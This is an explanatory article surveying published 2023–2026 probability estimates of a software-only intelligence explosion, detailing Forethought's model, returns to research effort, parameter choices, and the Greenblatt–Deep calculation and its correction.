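# Published probability estimates of a software-only intelligence explosion

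## What a software intelligence explosion is and what the estimates measure

A software intelligence explosion, sometimes called a "software-only singularity", is a period in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software does more AI research, and progress keeps accelerating without any growth in computing hardware. The broader idea dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote about machines in general, but later researchers treated software separately because a company can use better software almost immediately, while building a chip factory takes years. Between 2023 and 2026, forecasters, research groups and AI company staff estimated the probability of a software explosion or something close to it. Their estimates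 range from a few percent to more than half, partly because they are forecasting different events.

### How the loop works

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses "software" to mean everything except the hardware: the structure of the network, the training algorithm, the data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding". Scaffolding is the code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. Better software can do the same job with less computing power, or do a job that no earlier system could.

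Suppose a company has AI systems that can do all of its research. The systems propose experiments, write and run the code, and study the results, and occasionally they find a better way to train a model. The company uses that method to train its next system, and can then run more, faster or smarter copies on the same chips. This gives it more research labour for finding the next improvement, so the cycle can continue without waiting for new chips.

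The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of people leading AI companies employ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly estimates its size. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

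That calculation assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do, but the first ones may need more. Forethought considers a case in which an AI has to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, and the company would have to wait for efficiency gains before its workforce grew large.

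The starting point matters as much as the size of the explosion. Most analyses begin at full automation of AI research, when AI systems can replace every human researcher at an AI company, because until then the work still depends partly on people, whose number does not double when the software does. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and describes them as able to stand in for any remote research worker at a company advancing the state of the art. Other forecasters start earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a lower threshold, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a company could still depend on people to decide which experiments are worth running.

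### Loops that need chips or factories

AI could also speed up its own progress through hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish the software loop from a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. Each loop has a different delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Once existing factories adopt a new chip technology, they need many months to produce a useful stock, and building a new factory takes years.

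Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop can sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent. Their estimate rises to about 75 percent when the chip technology loop is added, and to about 90 percent with all three loops. So a forecaster can doubt a software explosion and still expect a slower intelligence explosion that leaves more time to see it coming.

Each loop also has a ceiling. For software, the ceiling is called "effective limits", the level beyond which nobody can make AI software meaningfully more efficient on a given stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching these limits, a gain they equate with about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

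### Returns to research effort

Software gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas, but each improvement also enlarges the workforce looking for the next one. Analysts measure the balance between these two effects by the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose software has just doubled, so the same chips run twice as much research labour. If the next doubling requires exactly twice as much work as the last, it takes the same amount of time, and r is 1. If it requires less than twice the work, it takes less time, and r is above 1. In the table below, the first doubling takes a month. The bottom row is Forethought's example, and the other two rows follow from the same formula.

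| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first five doublings (days) | Time for software to improve 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 times as much | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | about 100 days |
| 1 | twice as much | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | about 150 days |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times as much | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | about 300 days |

The growth in the top row cannot continue indefinitely. If r stayed at 1.5, each doubling would take less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about five months. r has to drop below 1 somewhere before the effective limits, and how far software improves before then is a separate uncertainty. The bottom row shows that progress could be fast even without an explosion in the strict sense. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in under a year, which Forethought compares, very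 roughly, with a year of today's progress from software, hardware and spending combined.

The mathematics behind the threshold is short. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is research labour, λ says how much extra labour helps, and β says how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation the labour is itself AI, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, and since r is λ divided by β, this is the condition that r exceeds 1.

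The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. The table sets λ to 1, which assumes that twice as many researchers always do twice as much. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last one instead of 79 percent. Two people can therefore agree on r and disagree about how dramatic the result would be. Estimates of r from past data tend to be somewhat above 1, but most of their error ranges extend below 1.

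### Effective compute

To say that AI progress has tripled in speed, forecasters need a measure of progress. They usually use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. In an example from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half the compute for the same performance, so effective compute has grown fourfold. METR's more exact measure is how much more compute a team would have needed to match the new model with the old model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. In a software explosion, training compute stays fixed and all the growth in effective compute comes from better software.

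The scale is less reliable for comparing models far apart in ability, the comparison forecasters most need, because two such models may share no benchmark that is informative about both. Earlier work compared models by how well they predict text, but this measure misses most of what later training adds to reasoning models. METR resorted to a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. A tenfold gain in effective compute also does not mean ten times as many researchers. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how to convert gains in training efficiency into research labour, and existing estimates of r for AI research are based on training efficiency.

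### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues list four factors that counteract the loop. The first is diminishing returns, which r already accounts for. Based on limited data, they think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion.

The second friction is a shortage of compute and data. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a million extra AI researchers would have to share the same fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The little that exists suggests that a software explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but it may be possible if small experiments are a good guide to large systems. Training data could also run short, since the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace. AI research has an advantage over biology here, because an AI agent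 can quickly test whether a code change helps.

The third friction is tasks that are hard to automate. If AI does 95 percent of the work a thousand times faster, the remaining 5 percent limits the overall speed. Nobody has good data on which tasks those would be. Full automation, by definition, leaves no such tasks, which is one reason a forecast that starts from full automation can be higher than one that starts from today.

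The last friction is training time. Large training runs can take three months or more, however capable the AI systems doing the research are. Companies could partly avoid this delay by improving a finished model through further training, or by using some of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency would let a company cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress. They judge the whole route to an explosion coherent and consistent with the evidence so far, but do not give it a probability.

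### What a published number refers to

Most of the published estimates can be classified by which event the forecaster names, what the forecaster assumes has already happened, and the date by which the event must occur.

"It could happen" means that the loop would sustain itself if nobody stopped or slowed it. "It will happen after automation" means that acceleration actually follows once AI systems have replaced the human researchers, allowing for anything governments and companies do to stop or slow it. "It will happen by 2029" means that both automation and the resulting acceleration occur by then. One person could consistently give these claims probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent.

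Davidson and colleagues give a 50 percent probability that a software intelligence explosion could happen, without specifying a date. Their estimate leaves out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and they say it would be lower if everything were taken into account.

The estimates also define the event differently. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen count growth as a software-only singularity only if it is faster than exponential and comes from AI labour alone, with the compute input fixed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a well-known scenario, describes vast improvement over months to years, driven primarily by more efficient use of compute. Because the first definition concerns acceleration and the second concerns speed, progress can meet one without meeting the other, as the r = 0.7 row above shows.

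METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with top records for forecasting accuracy) whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would be a threefold speed-up. Growth from extra hardware counts towards it, and the speed-up need not be self-sustaining.

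Eli Lifland's forecasts in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also account for hardware. He estimates how long AI will take to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, defined there as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model behind his forecasts gives the share of simulations in which progress keeps accelerating through "research taste" (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them) alone, which is closer to measuring a pure software loop.

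*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) forecasts a step that would come before a software intelligence explosion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent probability that AI able to build its own successor with no human involved will exist by the forecast date. Clark thinks fairly uncreative systems could do this, though they would improve themselves more slowly than inventive ones. Clark gives no probability that an explosion would follow, so the 60 percent is not an estimate of that outcome.

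| Who | When | Number | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | March 2025 | about 50% | After full automation, the software loop alone sustains acceleration, absent human obstacles; no date |
| METR, experts | August 2025 | 20% (median) | Threefold speed-up in effective compute growth over two years, before 2029 |
| METR, superforecasters | August 2025 | 8% (median) | The same |
| METR, both groups | August 2025 | 20.5% (experts), 18% (superforecasters) | The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects |
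| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | December 2025 | 38% of simulations | After full automation, better research taste alone makes each doubling of the research speed-up faster than the last; no date |
| Lifland, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | December 2025 | 30% (under 1 year), 60% (under 3 years) | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, with hardware growing |
| Clark | May 2026 | 30% (2027), over 60% (end of 2028) | AI able to build its own successor without human involvement |

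## Forethought's estimate of about 60 percent

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60 percent to each of two events. The first is that software progress keeps accelerating for at least a while after the initial jump in speed when AI takes over all AI research. The second is that a software explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. The first probability depends only on r, and the second on four uncertain parameters.

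### The argument before the number

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion was plausible, but they gave no probability. They compared the growth in research effort with the resulting improvements in software. Much of their evidence on r came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

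Eth and Davidson gave the computer vision figure more weight than the other four, which they thought less relevant to leading AI systems. The computer vision figure is still flawed, partly because Epoch AI used the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort. It also measured how efficiently people could train a system, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently a company can run the system. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was about 1 to 4, which they lowered to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would no longer be growing. That range leaves open whether progress would accelerate. The August paper put a probability distribution on r and also estimated how fast an explosion would start and how far it could go.

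### The model

Davidson and Houlden start from three equations:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (b · L)^α · (c · C)^(1−α)

L = d · S

S is the level of software, R is the total research input, L is cognitive labour and C is compute for experiments. The first equation has the same form as the one Chan and colleagues use, and λ and β have the same meanings. The second equation combines labour and compute, with α as the weight on labour. In the third, labour grows in proportion to software because AI does all the labour after full automation. C stays fixed, and a, b, c and d are constants chosen to match the initial growth rates.

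Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives the time each doubling of software takes compared with the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)

Davidson and Houlden then define p = λα and r = λα/β, which turns the exponent into p(1/r − 1). Doublings get shorter only if r is above 1. Their central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 97 percent as long as the last, so the acceleration is mild. If compute for experiments grew as fast as the labour instead of staying fixed, α would drop out of the formula and r would double to 2.4.

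Davidson and Houlden keep software from improving without limit when r is above 1 by setting a ceiling at the effective limits and subtracting a constant amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches 0 at the ceiling. An r that starts at 1.2 falls to 1 after one sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, while an r that starts at 3.6 stays above 1 for 72 percent of them. In this model, every explosion eventually slows down, and a higher starting r makes it both faster and longer.

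The calculation is a few lines of code that double the software, add the time that took, work out the length of the next doubling, lower r and repeat. A "doubling" means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. The first doubling takes three months divided by the initial speed-up, because Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They started from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shortened that to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because better training also produces more capable researchers.

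To get probabilities, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the parameters at random from their ranges many times and counts the outcomes.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to effective limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

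The distance to effective limits has a uniform distribution, so every value in its range is equally likely. The other three parameters have log-uniform distributions, so two ranges are equally likely if their endpoints have the same ratio. For example, r is as likely to be between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6.

The range for p has the least support. The parameter p measures how many times the pace of progress doubles if a company suddenly doubles its parallel labour. Davidson and Houlden estimate it by multiplying λ, for which they know of no good evidence, by an assumed 0.5 for labour's share of software progress. Since p affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens, it matters less than r.

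### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

"Full automation" could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system, or with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden assume a case in between, in which the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person. That multiplies cognitive labour by 900. Progress speeds up by much less, because the copies duplicate some of one another's work and share the same compute for experiments.

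They estimated the speed-up in several ways:

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers' direct estimates | 10 times |
| The same researchers' estimates for each source of gains | 28 times |
| AI researchers' estimates of how much less compute would slow them down | 21 times |
| AI 2027's analysis of particular gains | 5 times for a superhuman coder, 417 times for a superhuman AI researcher |
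| The model's own equations | 15 times |

In the last row, having 30 times as many copies multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or about 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together they multiply it by about 15. Speed helps more than copies because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work. The first row is converted from the five researchers' answers, which averaged a fivefold speed-up in overall AI progress. If software provides only half of that progress, software has to improve ten times as fast to produce the same speed-up.

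The median of 8 is lower than every figure in the table except the superhuman coder's. Davidson and Houlden chose it to be cautious, since weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives. Their choice and most of its inputs are judgements. Two of the table's five rows come from the same five people, whose answers nearly tripled when they considered each source of gains separately.

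### How r came down to 1.2

The median for r starts from Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought then adjusts it five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | about 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding add further gains | about 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | about 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy improvements at ever larger hardware scales | about 1.7 |
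| Software moves closer to its limits by 2030 | about 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles r. Davidson and Houlden assume that when the company uses a doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable model, the gain is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5.

The fourth adjustment is based on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, holding performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden take the slower rate as a better guide to what researchers could do without larger computers, so they multiply r by 9/16. For the last adjustment, they assume that r falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress and that software gains about three orders of magnitude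 by 2030.

As a check, they estimated r from efficiency gains alone, leaving out the value of smarter researchers. They got about 1 to 2 and concluded that r was fairly likely to be above 1. But this estimate omits the three downward adjustments in the table, which together cut r by about 70 percent. Applying them would lower the efficiency-only estimate to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on the value of a more capable AI researcher, which is among the hardest things to measure.

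Davidson and Houlden set the range at three times higher and three times lower than 1.2. The probability that r exceeds 1 then follows from the log-uniform distribution:

P(r > 1) = ln(3.6 / 1) / ln(3.6 / 0.4) = ln(3.6) / ln(9) = 1.281 / 2.197 ≈ 0.58

This 58 percent is the first of the two "about 60 percent" figures. It depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its endpoints. If every value between 0.4 and 3.6 were equally likely, the probability would be 81 percent.

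Davidson and colleagues give a 50 percent probability to the software loop, which is nearly the same event, and they cite this same range for r in support. Their estimate and Forethought's are therefore not independent evidence.

### How far software could improve

The distance to effective limits has two parts. The first is the gap in efficiency between AI training and human learning. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company trains its first fully automated researcher with 10^28 calculations. They estimate a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24, because the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^15 calculations a second for about a billion seconds, or 30 years. AI training would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Since both figures are uncertain, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

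The second part is how far human learning is from the best possible learning. Here they list seven ways to do better than the brain:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Train on far more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spend more of the training on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Use better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escape the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
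| Combine and extend what makes some people more able than others | 3 to 10 times |
| Find a better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Coordinate by sharing internal states instead of language | 3 to 10 times |

The first entry has the most support. A rule of thumb for language models is to train on about 20 pieces of data per adjustable connection. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10^9 in 30 years. Applying the rule to the brain suggests that a better balance between connections and data would save about 4.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, though the rule may not hold for brains.

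Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that some entries might overlap, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first part gives the range of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

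### Why the two 60s differ

The full simulation produces these probabilities:

| Progress compressed | Into one year or less | Into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A "year of progress" here means a year at the 2020 to 2024 pace, counting gains from both hardware and software. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half of those gains. With hardware fixed, software has to make six years of its own progress to match three years of total progress. At one doubling every three months, that is 24 doublings.

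If the initial speed-up is 8 and r stays at exactly 1, progress never accelerates after the initial jump. But each doubling takes about 11 days, so 24 of them take nine months, and the company makes three years of progress in less than one. This case counts towards the 57 percent but not the 58 percent. If the initial speed-up is only 2 and r starts at 1.1, progress does accelerate, but the first doubling takes six weeks, and 24 doublings would take more than two years even if r never fell. This case counts only towards the 58 percent.

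Eth and Davidson had described a more extreme case in Forethought's March report. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, each doubling would take longer than the last, yet software would still double about 30 times in the first year. They equated this with about five years of progress at the current rate. Progress would then fall to about 1.5 years' worth in the second year and about one year's worth in the third.

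Compressing ten years of AI progress into one is much harder, because effective limits must be more than ten orders of magnitude away and r must stay favourable until software gets close to them. Compressing thirty years into one would need about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, or a new kind of AI that progressed without large increases in effective compute.

Forethought notes that three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. Effective compute grew roughly a millionfold over those six years. Davidson and Houlden use a rough conversion by Greenblatt to suggest that another gain of that size could take a company from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

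### Two variations

The main simulation leaves out the time it takes to train each new model, which Davidson and Houlden tested separately. If the pace of software progress doubles, training runs have to take half as long to keep up, which uses up some of the efficiency gains. With r at 2.5 and p at 0.3, software doubles about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Allowing for shorter training runs raises this to about six, which has a negligible effect on the results.

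The other is the period before full automation. In the "gradual boost" version, AI at first speeds up software progress by only 10 percent, and this boost grows over five years.

| Version | 3 years in 1 | 10 years in 1 | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| Gradual boost | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

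The gradual start makes an extreme explosion more likely because Davidson and Houlden also changed the parameters. Since the simulation starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain, they raised the median r to 1.7 and the distance to effective limits to between 9 and 19 orders of magnitude. Davidson later explained that the gradual version gives a slower takeoff if those parameters stay the same. The increase from 18 to 32 percent therefore shows how sensitive the ten-year figure is to the inputs.

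### The authors' warnings

Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. They are more confident that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and possibly more than ten times as fast.

Forethought's 57 percent estimate is conditional on full automation having already happened, and it assumes no pauses for people to understand what the AI systems are doing, make them safe or check the legal risks.

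Some of the simplifications make the estimate too low. Companies would probably keep adding chips during an explosion, but the simulation holds the number of chips fixed. Other simplifications make the estimate too high. Early AI systems may use up more of the easy improvements than the parameters allow for, and companies may have to use a lot of compute to generate good training data, which they did not need to do before. The assumption that r falls by the same amount with each doubling could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before software reaches its limits, or hold steady until it is close to them.

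The model also assumes smooth trends. It doesn't account for the possibility that superhuman AI might discover a radically better approach, or that the current approach might stop yielding much progress soon after full automation. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect it to understate the chances of both very large and very small explosions.

### The dispute over the ceiling

In an online comment on the paper, Lukas Finnveden objected that the range for effective limits was too narrow. An earlier version of the paper had first put the high end for improvements beyond the human brain at 12 orders of magnitude, then lowered it to 10. Finnveden added up the individual estimates and got 14. That did not seem so extreme to Finnveden for the limits of arbitrarily advanced technology, given that transistor costs had fallen by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

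Davidson agreed that the sum was 14 and corrected it, but kept 10 in the main results. He then reran the model with 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 15 percent to about 25 percent. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10 percent. Davidson thought 16 was a reasonable choice, though he considered it too high himself.

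Finnveden also pointed out a weakness in one of the paper's reasons for caution, that Epoch AI had found no efficiency gains much larger than a hundredfold. Those gains came from reaching the same performance with less compute. An explosion would mostly use the same compute to reach higher performance, where there may be more room to improve. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument.

Davidson replied that transistors had started out far worse than anything evolution had produced. He estimated that the brain's energy efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the physical limit for conventional computing. But that limit applies to hardware, so it does little to settle how efficiently software can learn.

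Another reader asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson conceded that this entry was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about how far AI could improve on the brain, asked them to guess the gains, and had others review the results. He also agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's range, which would put more weight on very dramatic explosions. That uncertainty is a serious problem for the 18 percent figure but matters much less for the 57 percent, because software can make three years' worth of progress well before it reaches even the lowest ceiling in the range.

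### Compute, data and the 2026 follow-up

Changing another assumption could lower both results. The model's second equation sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, so extra AI researchers can always speed up progress, however little compute each has. If the elasticity is even slightly below 1, progress has a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed.

Davidson had examined this problem in an April 2025 research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* He judged that an elasticity of 1, which the March report had also assumed, was probably a bit too high. He gave a tentative 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. That is about five years of progress in one year, which falls between the August paper's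 thresholds of three and ten years. His range is broadly compatible with that paper's estimates of 57 percent for the lower threshold and 18 percent for the higher one.

The note also suggests that the elasticity assumption is the weakest point of the August results. Davidson found that a slightly lower elasticity makes little difference while AI labour is up to about 1,000 times the human contribution, but a large difference once it passes 100,000 times. In the August model, AI labour starts at 900 times the human level and doubles whenever software does. Twenty-four doublings multiply it by another 17 million times. Even the three-year result therefore relies on the assumption far outside the range where a slightly lower elasticity would make little difference.

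Davidson returned to the subject in September 2026 in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, but gave no new probability. He mainly concluded that shortages of training data would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. He said he would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

One source of delay is data quality. AI companies have improved their training data partly by collecting the best work of human experts, but once AI surpasses those experts, it has to create better examples itself. Davidson wrote that forecasts of a software explosion, including his own, have been too aggressive if this makes data much harder to improve. Another source of delay is what he calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned existing AI techniques partly from millions of documents written by people, and no such documents will exist for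 techniques that AI invents. He argues that both problems would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If a bottleneck stretched a four-month step to six months and a one-month step to six weeks, the second step would still be much shorter than the first.

He also preferred a new starting point, "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much research progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. Because people and AI have different strengths, he guesses that together they might supply ten times as much cognitive labour as the people alone. That would make software progress about three times as fast, and overall AI progress about twice as fast. These increases are much smaller than 900 times the labour and a median speed-up of 8.

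The most relevant caveat to the 60 percent is that past software progress may have depended partly on growing hardware, because some new algorithms work better when companies train larger models. Forethought suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r and could "very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving the whole 2025 range for r would cut the chance that r exceeds 1 from 58 to about 27 percent. That probably overstates the drop, because Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r from 3 to 1.7 for a closely related reason.

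Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies the same weakness in earlier analyses. It also notes that some of them used estimates of software progress that were too low, which had the opposite effect of making an explosion look less likely. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear.

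## Safety researchers who put the odds near even

In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the probability that a software-only singularity is feasible at "roughly 50%". He was replying to a sceptic in the comments under a post he wrote with Mallen, and he supported the estimate with a calculation that he warned would be "a bit sloppy". A reader then found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected result was just below the level at which progress accelerates. Greenblatt still raised his estimate to about 60% during the same discussion.

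### More than 500 times above trend

Greenblatt used "feasible" to mean that the loop could carry effective compute more than 500 times above its trend, which he equated with over five years of algorithmic progress. (Growth of 3.5 times a year, the middle of his range, compounds to about 525 times over five years.) The estimate is not tied to a particular date. The definition still applies if a company is also buying large numbers of chips, as long as software alone could have produced the same increase.

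At Forethought's rate of roughly tenfold a year from hardware and software together, a 500-fold gain equals about 2.7 years of progress. Greenblatt's threshold is therefore close to Forethought's threshold of three years, although he did not require the gain to arrive within one year.

### Inputs from recent history

Greenblatt tried to use recent trends in language models to estimate whether doubling the output of a company's researchers would more than double the rate of algorithmic progress.

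| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 3 to 4 times a year | His reading of the trend, raised from 3 after DeepSeek-V3 and the first reasoning models |
| Compute for research | 4 times a year | Growth in training hardware, on the assumption that research compute keeps pace |
| Research labour | 1.6 times a year | Staff numbers triple, but average quality falls, so he counts a doubling and then discounts it |
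| Weights | 0.4 on compute, 0.6 on labour | A guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times slower |

Greenblatt discounted for researchers working in parallel by raising the doubling of labour to the power 0.7, which gives 1.6. He took the 0.7 from Davidson's earlier takeoff model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The weight on compute is the base-10 logarithm of 2.5, or about 0.4.

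The 2.5 figure came from "some guesses and some poll questions". One commenter worried that such polls make labour look more important than it is, because companies employ most of their researchers where labour is most useful.

### The mistake

Greenblatt first divided a year's growth in software by a year's growth in the combined inputs:

3.5 / (4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6) ≈ 1.52

He then multiplied by 2^0.6, the effect of doubling labour while compute stays fixed, and got 2.3. Since this was more than 2, doubling labour seemed to more than double the rate of progress.

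A commenter called Deep, who claimed no expertise and had worked through the problem with Claude, pointed out that the answer depends on the period measured. Measuring the same trends over six months instead of a year gives 1.87, which fails the test.

Growth rates don't have this problem. In the model that Chan and colleagues also use, software can grow at a steady rate only if the extra research input exactly offsets the growing difficulty of new ideas. The ratio λ/β must then equal the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. During a software explosion only the labour part of that input grows, so Deep multiplied the ratio by labour's weight of 0.6:

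0.6 × ln(3.5) / (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 1.6) = 0.6 × 1.253 / 0.837 ≈ 0.90

The threshold is now 1, so at 0.90 each doubling of software takes slightly longer than the last. If algorithms improve by a factor of 4 a year instead of 3.5, the result is 0.99. Deep originally put this faster case at 1.05, above the threshold, because of a small arithmetic error that Greenblatt noticed. Greenblatt accepted the new method but said he did not feel confident in verifying it.

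The guess about compute matters just as much. The 0.90 rises to 1.17 if researchers with a tenth of the compute would work only 2 times slower, and falls to 0.72 if they would work 3 times slower.

### How much labour a better algorithm buys

Deep's calculation leaves out the conversion from training efficiency to research labour, which Greenblatt had estimated in an appendix to his comment. He guessed that doubling training efficiency is about as hard as making a model 2.4 times (2^1.25) cheaper to run. A cheaper model lets the company run more copies, subject to the 0.7 discount, and each copy also runs faster, by about the cube root of the cost reduction. Together these give an exponent of 1.25 × (0.7 + 0.3/3), or exactly 1. Greenblatt called the round number a coincidence and raised it to 1.1 because the company could also work directly on speed and quality. He said he was unsure about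 the 1.25 and thought anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible. Applying that range without the increase to 1.1 would change Deep's 0.90 to between 0.36 and 1.44.

Davidson objected that the appendix covered cheaper and faster AI researchers but not smarter ones. Counting gains in intelligence too, he estimated that one doubling of algorithmic efficiency yields about two doublings of labour. Greenblatt agreed and put the square of 3.5 into Deep's formula, which doubled the result from 0.90 to 1.8.

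The table applies the formula to several conversions. Each column heading is the amount by which research labour grows when training efficiency doubles.

| Algorithmic progress per year | 2 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| 3.5 times | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| 4 times | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.39 | 1.99 |

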